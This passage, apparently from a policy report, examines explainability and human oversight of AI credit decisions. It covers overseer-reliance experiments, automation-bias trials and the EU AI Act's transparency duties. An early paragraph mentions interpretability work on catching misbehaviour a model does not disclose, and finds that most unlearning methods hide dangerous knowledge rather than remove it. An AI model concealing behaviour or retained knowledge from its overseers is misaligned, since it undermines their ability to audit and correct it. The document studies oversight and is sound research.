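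The developers' research teams have also narrowed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim to understand fully how models work. It now gives priority to catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text, and to finding out why it happened. After real incidents, these investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted.

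This work helps the developer decide whether to release a model and how to repair it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also showed that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, so even a developer with full access to the model will sometimes prefer a detector that offers no explanation.

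The bank's officer has ten minutes and one file, and she can't learn from a diagram of neurons whether the agent looked up the right firm. The validator might get more from these research methods if the supplier applied them for her. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions reveal user traits that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. If the supplier found that the lending agent represented applicants' gender although the files never stated it, the validator would know to test whether gender affected the recommendations. The finding alone wouldn't show that it did, so she would still have to change the names and other clues to gender in old files, run the agent again and compare the results.

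### Legibility for agents

An agent's log can show the bank exactly what happened without explaining it. The log for the courier's application might have 400 entries, including every page the agent opened and every query it sent. The validator could reconstruct the whole case from it in a day, but the officer would give up after the first screen.

A May 2026 meeting in Singapore of experts from AI companies, governments and universities produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Two of them separate these cases. Auditability concerns whether someone can reconstruct an agent's actions, and legibility concerns whether people can understand them. To be legible, an agent must show its plans, choice of tools and intermediate steps in terms that deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders can understand. Legibility is close to intelligibility and covers both the officer and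 the courier. Like the Lords committee's phrase, it specifies the people but not the tasks.

The principle also divides the work:

| Who | Task | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Build an interface that makes plans, tool choices and intermediate steps comprehensible, instead of listing actions in an opaque log | Show that the agent found two firms and matched one by name only |
| Deployer | Choose which important decisions the system flags to users as they happen, and above what threshold | Flag every register match in which the address differs |
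| Both, with the rest of the industry | Agree how agents explain their actions to people and to other agents | Let the bank's agent report to the supplier's in a standard form |

One proposal for the developer's part is a standard packet that combines a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and signs of whether the agent kept to the rules. This combination is sensible because the summary is quick to read but may be unfaithful, for the same reasons as any other text a model writes about itself. The inputs and outputs are recorded by the software around the model, so they show what happened at each step. An officer who doubts the statement "the applicant's firm went bankrupt" can open the register entry next to it and see that the address belongs to somebody else.

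This will work only if the bank sets the threshold well, which the developer can't do for it. If the bank flags nothing, the wrong match stays in the log, where only a validator would find it, but officers who see a flag on every search will learn to click through. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have both warned about this habit with requests for approval. The right setting depends on which of the agent's mistakes are common and costly in this bank's lending, which the bank can learn by reviewing a few hundred finished cases by hand.

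## How to test whether deployers and overseers understand

A bank can test whether a loan officer understands a model by giving her old applications, letting her use the model on them, and recording what she does. Researchers have run many such tests, mostly with members of the public or doctors and rarely with loan officers.

### Predicting, catching errors and relying

The simplest test, which researchers call simulation, is to have the officer read an application and guess the model's score before seeing it. If she guesses *u* and the model returns *m*, her error is |*m* − *u*|. The officer in the courier's case would have failed this test, because she mistook the shares in an explanation for the effect of changing one fact.

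A second test is to give the officer files that the model got wrong and check whether she notices. To choose these files, the bank needs to know the right answers. It knows which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. The test files will therefore come mostly from loans the bank made, and will include few applicants like the courier.

The third test measures reliance, meaning what the officer does with the model's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on this. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people first decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their minds. This order shows whether the advice influenced them or they simply agreed with it already. It also allows researchers to calculate two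 rates:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right, the share in which she switched to the model's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where she was right at first and the model was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

Ideally both are 100%. An officer who always follows the model scores 100% and 0%, and one who ignores it scores 0% and 100%.

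Someone can do well on one test and badly on another. An officer might predict every score correctly but not know which scores are wrong. The officer who learned from experience that seasonal businesses repay might be poor at guessing scores but good at knowing when to overrule them. The test for someone who advises applicants should therefore be prediction, and anyone who decides on loans should be tested on knowing when to rely on the scores.

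### Why asking people is not enough

Officers' own answers are a weak guide to whether they understand the model, although asking them is easier than testing them and the EU expert group's checklist suggests it. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and that people who distrust a system may still have to rely on it. Neither trust nor distrust shows whether they can tell good advice from bad.

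People's ratings can also differ from their behaviour. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple model and its formula reported more confidence in its predictions than those who saw a more complex model with its formula hidden, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But both groups departed from the model's predictions by the same amount. When the team repeated the experiment with lower prices, the difference in confidence disappeared.

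Experts can be overconfident too. Kaur et al. (2024) note that several studies have found people misusing and over-trusting interpretability tools. In an earlier experiment, 11 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company used either SHAP or another such tool to examine a model that predicted income. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find. In one, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed, and one who saw the jump decided it made sense because the tool showed it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

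In a follow-up survey of 197 practitioners, only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction represented. Some respondents saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important facts appeared most important. They were less confident in the model than respondents who saw the correct charts, but considered it just as ready to use.

In that survey, people who felt sure of their understanding tended to read the charts more accurately. A bank could therefore use self-ratings to find officers who know they don't understand, but it would still have to test those who feel confident.

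### What overruling does to the result

Suppose the bank tests its officers on 20 old loans, and the model is right on 15 of them. The officers overrule it on three of the five it got wrong and three of the 15 it got right.

| | Correct where the model was right (15) | Correct where the model was wrong (5) | Total correct (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Officers wrongly overrule 3 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
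| Officers wrongly overrule 1 | 14 | 3 | 17 |

The developer could truthfully report that officers catch 60% of the model's errors. Yet the officers and the model together get 15 out of 20 decisions right, the same as the model alone. If the officers had still caught three errors but wrongly overruled only one decision, the result would be 17.

The same calculation works for any model. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and officers overrule it in a share *c* of its errors and a share *w* of its correct answers, the share of correct decisions is

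*a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c*

This is higher than *a* only if

*w < c(1 − a)/a*

With *a* = 75% and *c* = 60%, officers have to keep wrongful overrides below 20% of the model's correct answers, and three out of 15 is exactly at that limit. If the model is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to about 3%. So an officer who improves on a poor model may do harm when the bank replaces it with a better one.

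A test that includes many model errors can therefore make officers look better than they are. Suppose the officers who scored 17 out of 20 go back to their normal work, where the model is right 95% of the time. If they still catch 60% of its errors and wrongly overrule one correct answer in 15, out of 1,000 applications they will correct 30 of the 50 errors but overturn about 63 correct decisions. The number of errors rises from 50 to about 83. They might overrule a better model less often, but the bank can't assume they will.

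### Making the test a release criterion

The forty-application test suggested earlier requires an officer to catch eight of the model's ten bad errors, which she could do by overruling all forty decisions. To work as a release criterion, the test also needs a limit on mistaken overrulings, for example no more than four of the thirty decisions the model got right. An officer who meets both requirements gets at least 34 decisions right, compared with 30 for the model alone.

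The developer and the bank could run the test like this:

1. They agree on the pass mark and choose the files before anyone sees a result.
2. Officers decide each file alone, then see the model's score and explanation and decide again.
3. A second group of officers sees the score without the explanation.
4. The validator compares the joint results with those of the officers alone and the model alone, and recalculates them for the model's error rate in normal use.
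5. If the officers fail, the developer changes the display, the training or the model, and tests again on new files. The release waits until they pass.

Comparison with the second group shows whether the explanation helps, since officers might do just as well with the score alone. Without this comparison, a developer could credit its explanations with an improvement that came from the score.

An officer can do well on a small test by luck. Someone who overruled four of the 20 loans at random would have about a 3% chance of catching at least three of the five errors, so among thirty officers who guessed, one would probably do this well. Results pooled over many officers and several hundred files are more reliable. The bank should also count wrongful refusals and bad loans separately, because they harm different people.

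A large developer could do all of this, and Microsoft's internal standard already requires evaluating whether people can understand a system's behaviour.

### Early experiments on explanations

Researchers long expected that people would use a model better if they could see how it worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Everyone saw the same New York apartments and predicted prices, but the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

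People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they didn't follow its advice more closely than people given the eight-fact model with its workings hidden, even though following it would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though seeing it made them better at prediction.

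The visible formula probably gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In later experiments, when a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. When people had to estimate every price before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A bank could easily apply both findings by asking officers for a provisional decision before showing the score and by marking unusual applications, such as those from self-employed people.

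Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, identified a flaw in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In those studies, the model alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one, on loan defaults, people did better with the model's help, but the model alone did better still. Explanations had helped by getting people to agree with a more accurate model, which doesn't require them to understand it.

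Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 crowd workers. In two tasks, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence level were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted were right 88% of the time.

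Explanations didn't significantly improve the results on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In a pilot study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the software also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer, but they did no better overall. Even explanations written by a person didn't significantly improve accuracy. But on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

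Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and deliberately biased some of the AI models that advised them. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. A biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it came with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations highlighted that the model was using irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians had to recognise that these signs were irrelevant and then reject the advice, and apparently few did.

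### Automation bias with language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Green (2021) describes two forms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. In an omission error, the officer fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for instance by refusing the courier even though the bank statements contradict the model.

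A language model may make commission errors more likely, because it gives its advice in fluent prose and can supply a reason for anything. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to judge AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group, after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the advice offered to the first group was wrong, far more than a bank would accept in a product, so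 the trial measures how vulnerable physicians are to errors, not how much harm the model would do in ordinary use.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's real errors instead. 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with an answer from a language model that cited medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

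The citations affected both kinds of reliance. The table shows how often physicians acted correctly when they disagreed with the model and either they or the model was right.

| Situation | A citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

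Citations helped physicians accept good advice, but when a citation appeared to support a wrong answer, most physicians gave up a correct one. The second row covers only 48 decisions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The physicians also judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer, so part of the pattern may come from difficult questions where both the sources and the answers were misleading.

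According to the published counts, the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' accuracy improved by almost 12 points, but they would have done better by copying the model's answer every time. A hospital that compared only their accuracy before and after would be partly right to call this a success, but the improvement doesn't show that the physicians were effective overseers.

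Other medical trials have had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4, now several generations old. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

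Some specialists resist wrong advice better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists' accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. The rate is low partly because the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, or 10%, pathologists clearly adopted a wrong answer and did worse as a result. A bank should ask how often the model misleads users when it is wrong, since the overall rate mostly reflects the quality of the model.

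In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with 25% as the threshold that mattered. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, and 29 of these changes were right and 38 wrong. Time pressure didn't make the wrong changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse. That would matter to a bank whose officers have ten minutes for each file.

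### What the combined evidence shows about explanations

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, a moderate improvement. It is harder for people with AI to beat whichever of the two is better alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues made that comparison across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that the combinations did worse on average. The combinations did better than either partner when people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. Decision tasks, such as deciding on loans, tended to show losses, while content creation tasks showed gains. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

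*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no support, but only slightly better than with unexplained advice. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

Individual experiments show the same pattern. The last experiment in this table comes from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review that rated only eight of its studies at low risk of bias.

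| Who and what | Without AI | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Clinicians, respiratory failure, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Clinicians, respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Written reasons from a language model may not help either. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the company Okoone, describes an experiment by researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington in which people judged proposals. A recommendation alone, to pass or reject, brought their decisions closer to those of four experts, and adding a written rationale brought no further improvement.

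Positive results should be read alongside the cases used in the test. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the researchers showed participants only correct advice, a limitation they acknowledge. Someone who always agreed with the AI would get full marks on such a test, so it can show that explanations persuade people to accept good advice, but not that people would reject bad advice.

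The methods that Raees and Papangelis list as improving reliance on AI include second opinions and cognitive forcing, which requires people to engage with a case before accepting the AI's advice. Explanations based on features or examples had no effect in the experiments they list. But 20 of their 22 studies used novices and seven used a simulated AI, so a bank would have to test these methods on its own officers.

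Warnings about particular cases also look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. They may have understood ChatGPT no better and just relied on the traffic light as well. Relying on the light would still be useful, but it would fail whenever the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake, so a test should include cases where the light is wrong.

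### Green's case against human oversight policies

If people are poor at catching a model's errors, requiring a person to check its output could do more harm than having no such requirement. Green makes this argument about governments and notes that much of it applies to other organisations. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining the term.

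Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require, so the policies make faulty systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. But Green argues that judges often use their discretion to overrule such scores in punitive and racially biased ways. The court may have thought the tool was too unreliable to use without oversight, but it had little evidence that oversight would make the tool reliable enough.

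Oversight can also shift blame onto staff. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only a second opinion for staff to review. An organisation that talks this way can take credit when the system works and leave its staff to answer for its failures. In the loan example, the officer signed the courier's refusal, although the developer and the bank's managers had chosen the model and given her ten minutes per file.

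One reply is that people sometimes do catch errors. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Later medical trials add more examples, and the physicians in Chanda's experiment corrected far more answers than they spoiled. Green's claim that most research was against human oversight was fair in 2021 but is too sweeping now. But Chanda's physicians would have done better by copying the model, so the newer evidence doesn't show that human checking usually makes good models safer.

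Another reply is that oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that people have meaningful control only if they understand how a system decides, they can intervene effectively, and someone can trace responsibility for the result. On this view, an officer with ten minutes and an unexplained score never had real control, so her failures are not an argument against control. That seems right, and the trial with traffic lights suggests that better design helps. But Liu and Xu mostly describe what control requires, while Green wants evidence that a particular arrangement provides it. A test with a pass mark could supply both the missing definition and the evidence.

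Human review may also have purposes other than accuracy. Green accepts that justice in individual cases can require human judgement, because a person can respond to circumstances that the rules didn't foresee. The courier might value a conversation with an officer who can consider why she needs the van, even if it doesn't reduce the bank's total errors. That is a good reason to keep the officer, but it doesn't entitle the bank to tell its supervisor that the officer catches the model's mistakes.

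Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency could adopt the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. A private bank has no electorate to give that approval, but its validator or supervisor could demand the same evidence before officers start using the score.

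## What legislation requires of developers

Green wants organisations to show that human oversight works before they start using an algorithm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, does not require this, but it does require developers to supply some systems in a form that overseers can understand. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain products, such as medical devices. They also include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and judging whether a person is creditworthy, so the courier's bank is using a high-risk system.

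### What applies now

Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Credit assessment is among the postponed uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

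| Provision | Who should know or understand something | What | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Staff of developers and deployers | AI in general | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 53 | Companies building on a general-purpose model | Its capabilities and limitations | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 50 | People who deal with AI or see its output | That AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Affected people, such as the courier | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, on paper |
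| Article 13 | Deployers, such as the bank | How to interpret and use the output | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers, such as the loan officer | The system's capacities and limitations | 2 December 2027 |

The last two dates are for Annex III uses. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were both late. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a critic who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. That is mostly right for the rules on understanding AI decisions, since the amendment did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86.

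Article 50 took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. It covers chatbots, synthetic content, emotion recognition and deepfakes, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, and formal enforcement of the duties already in force began the same day. If the bank's agent emails the courier about a missing invoice, its developer must have designed it so that she learns she is dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This is the simplest form of transparency, and anyone can check it by reading the email.

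Many older systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, those duties apply to a system first sold before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Until then, the developer can keep selling new copies without meeting them. If the developer launches its scoring model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, a second bank could buy it in 2030 without the instructions that Article 13 requires. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. It isn't clear whether retraining a model on newer loans, which banks do every few years, would count as a significant design change.

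### The instructions that come with a system

Article 13 concerns the bank, as the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an official online copy of the amended text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Although the heading is "transparency", this requires intelligibility, because it specifies who must understand the output and what they must be able to do with it.

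The developer also has to supply instructions for use. For the loan model, they would include:

- how accurate the model is, by what measure, and what could make it less accurate
- foreseeable risks to people's fundamental rights
- how well it performs for particular groups, "when appropriate"
- what the input data should look like
- how people are meant to oversee it
- any changes to the model that the developer has already planned.

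These disclosures are more useful to a validator than most of what developers publish voluntarily. The instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", so a developer that buries its warning about self-employed borrowers on page 40 would be taking a legal risk. But the information has to be comprehensible "to deployers", and the deployer is a bank with thousands of employees, so the developer could argue that it has done enough if the validator understands the instructions but the loan officer doesn't.

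Under the Act, the right degree of transparency is one that lets the developer and deployer meet their other obligations. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), which discusses the Act's first draft, calls this a compliance-oriented kind of explainability. The standard is slightly circular because one of the bank's main obligations is to follow the instructions for use, so in this respect the instructions are good enough if the bank can follow them.

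For almost all the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the developer assesses its own system before the sale and declares that it complies, without needing outside approval. Outside bodies have a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. National authorities can inspect a system later, and breaches of the main duties carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. An inspector can easily see whether the instructions include an error rate. To find out whether they are comprehensible, the inspector would have to judge the text or test whether bankers understand it, which the Act doesn't require.

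### What overseers should be able to do

Article 14 comes closest to requiring that the loan officer understand the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

1. properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves oddly
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
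4. disregard or reverse the output in any particular case
5. stop the system.

This is a good list that covers both the knowledge the officer needs and the power to act on it. It goes well beyond the policies Green criticised, which mostly just add a person to the process.

However, the Act requires only that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A developer that gave the officer every opportunity to understand the model would have complied even if she misread the scores. The second item is weaker still, because someone can be aware of automation bias and still be affected by it. Training didn't protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from wrong advice.

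The Act sets a firmer rule for remote biometric identification systems. When one identifies someone, the deployer can't act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can check for two signatures, but these don't show that the signers understood the system, since they could both have misunderstood it in the same way.

Article 9 of the Act may contain a stronger test. It requires developers to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the tests must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 14 on oversight. Read strictly, this requires a developer to set a pass mark for oversight in advance, test whether people reach it, and hold back the product if they don't. A test using the forty old applications, with a limit on mistaken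 overrulings, would meet this requirement.

A developer would probably say that metrics and thresholds are for things like error rates, and that Article 14 only requires confirming that the screen shows the model's known weaknesses and that the override button works. Nothing in the text rules this out. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes the same choice between cheap checklists, which may not show whether oversight works, and more informative experiments, which are expensive and tied to one setting. Without further guidance, most developers will presumably choose the checklist.

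Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets developers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III test them in real conditions before release, alone or with prospective deployers, subject to safeguards. A developer could therefore run its oversight test with loan officers at the first bank that wants the product, but it isn't required to.

### What the bank has to do

Once the bank starts using the model, Article 26 applies. The bank has to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses AI to help decide about them. It must also give the job of oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as the European Commission's *Article 26* puts it, and with the necessary support. (For a bank, following the governance rules in financial services law counts as monitoring the system.)

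An officer with ten minutes per file might well lack the necessary support. But the Act doesn't define competence and leaves the bank free to organise its staff. The bank's easiest evidence would be a record that every officer had attended a course.

Splitting the duty this way also lets each company blame the other. If officers follow bad scores, the developer can cite the bank's short deadlines and limited training, while the bank can cite instructions that nobody could follow. An experiment with the bank's own officers would help settle the dispute, but neither company has a clear duty to run one.

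Lawmakers considered guaranteeing that individuals understand AI, and decided against it. Article 4 of the original AI Act required developers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty to support the development of AI literacy, without requiring companies to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The official reason was that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

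The concern is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus, but the new wording applies equally to a bank that uses a model to refuse loans. From December 2027, Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems. Until then, the weaker duty is the only one in the Act that deals with what the loan officer must know.

### Whether the Act requires explanation methods

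Lawyers and computer scientists have argued since the first draft over whether Articles 13 and 14 require developers to explain individual outputs, for example with Shapley values, or only to provide good instructions. The answer determines whether the loan officer's screen has to show reasons next to the 31%.

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) argues that both articles create explainability requirements. It cites the information that instructions must give about a system's capabilities and limitations, and the phrase "interpretation tools and methods" in Article 14, which it takes to refer to explainable AI. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) argues more carefully, distinguishing global explanations, which describe how a system works in general, from local ones, which explain a single output. The draft Act explicitly required only global explanations, through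 documentation and instructions. But an overseer has to interpret particular outputs correctly, which generally requires local explanations too, so the Act may require them indirectly.

In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), Panigutti and colleagues, several of them researchers at the European Commission, argue that the Act neither requires explanation methods nor bans black boxes. It pursues its aims through documentation and human oversight, and they think it would be unwise to interpret it as requiring techniques that still have serious technical limitations.

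All three papers discuss drafts, and the final wording supports Panigutti and colleagues' reading. Under the Commission's draft, overseers were to interpret the output taking into account "in particular" the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools. The final version introduces those tools with "for example". Lawmakers also replaced the requirement that overseers "fully understand" the system with one that they "properly understand" what is relevant. The final Article 13 requires developers to describe a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". That wording makes sense only if some lawful high-risk systems lack this ability.

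This last addition also addresses the claim in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) that the Act doesn't refer to explainability at all. The paper's other criticism still applies, because the Act sets no tangible threshold for how transparent a system must be.

The experiments on oversight support the same conclusion as the text. Explanations of single outputs have done little to help people catch a model's mistakes, so a duty to display Shapley values could add cost without improving oversight much. A global explanation, such as a note that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants, might help a loan officer more.

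But Panigutti and colleagues' reading still leaves developers with a demanding obligation, because Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. If a developer shows the officer only the figure 31%, it should have another way to ensure she can tell what the number means and when to doubt it. The developer can choose the method, but presumably must also show that it works.

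Part of the confusion comes from the Act's vocabulary. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) suggests that "explainability" makes a system's quality depend on whether someone judges that they understand its decision, while "transparency" sounds like a physical property that an instrument could measure. The paper concludes that lawmakers can't have meant only a measurable property, since they also required human oversight.

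### Explanations for the courier

According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The decision must also, in the person's own view, have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

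The bank might answer that its model estimated the courier's risk of default at 31%, above its 20% limit, that an officer confirmed the refusal, and that the main reasons were her card balance and her short time in business. This would probably satisfy the article's wording, and it is close to what Vredenburgh thinks applicants are owed. But she wouldn't learn from it what to change, or whether the model is usually wrong about people like her, which she would need to know to contest the refusal.

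BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations that had campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for fuller explanations that let consumers effectively challenge a decision. Businesses already have a guide to answering requests, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), written for Austria's social ministry. The Act itself gives no sample answer or deadline.

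It also isn't clear that anyone can use the right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus didn't postpone that part of the Act. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes the Annex III uses high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The more natural reading is that the right covers no systems until then. A court could disagree, since Annex III already lists the uses.

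Article 86 places the duty to explain entirely on the bank. If the bank's contract with the developer provides only the score, the bank will struggle to describe the main elements of its decision. So although the article doesn't mention developers, it gives their customers a reason to demand explanations from them.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The courier also has an older right, already in force, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018, this law has entitled people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

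After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a woman in Austria, known in the case as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, wouldn't tell her enough about how it had assessed her, and argued that its method was a trade secret. The dispute came before a court in Vienna, which asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" includes.

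The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce her credit profile. Neither a complex formula, such as the algorithm itself, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The developer that published its 12,301 numbers would therefore fail this test too.

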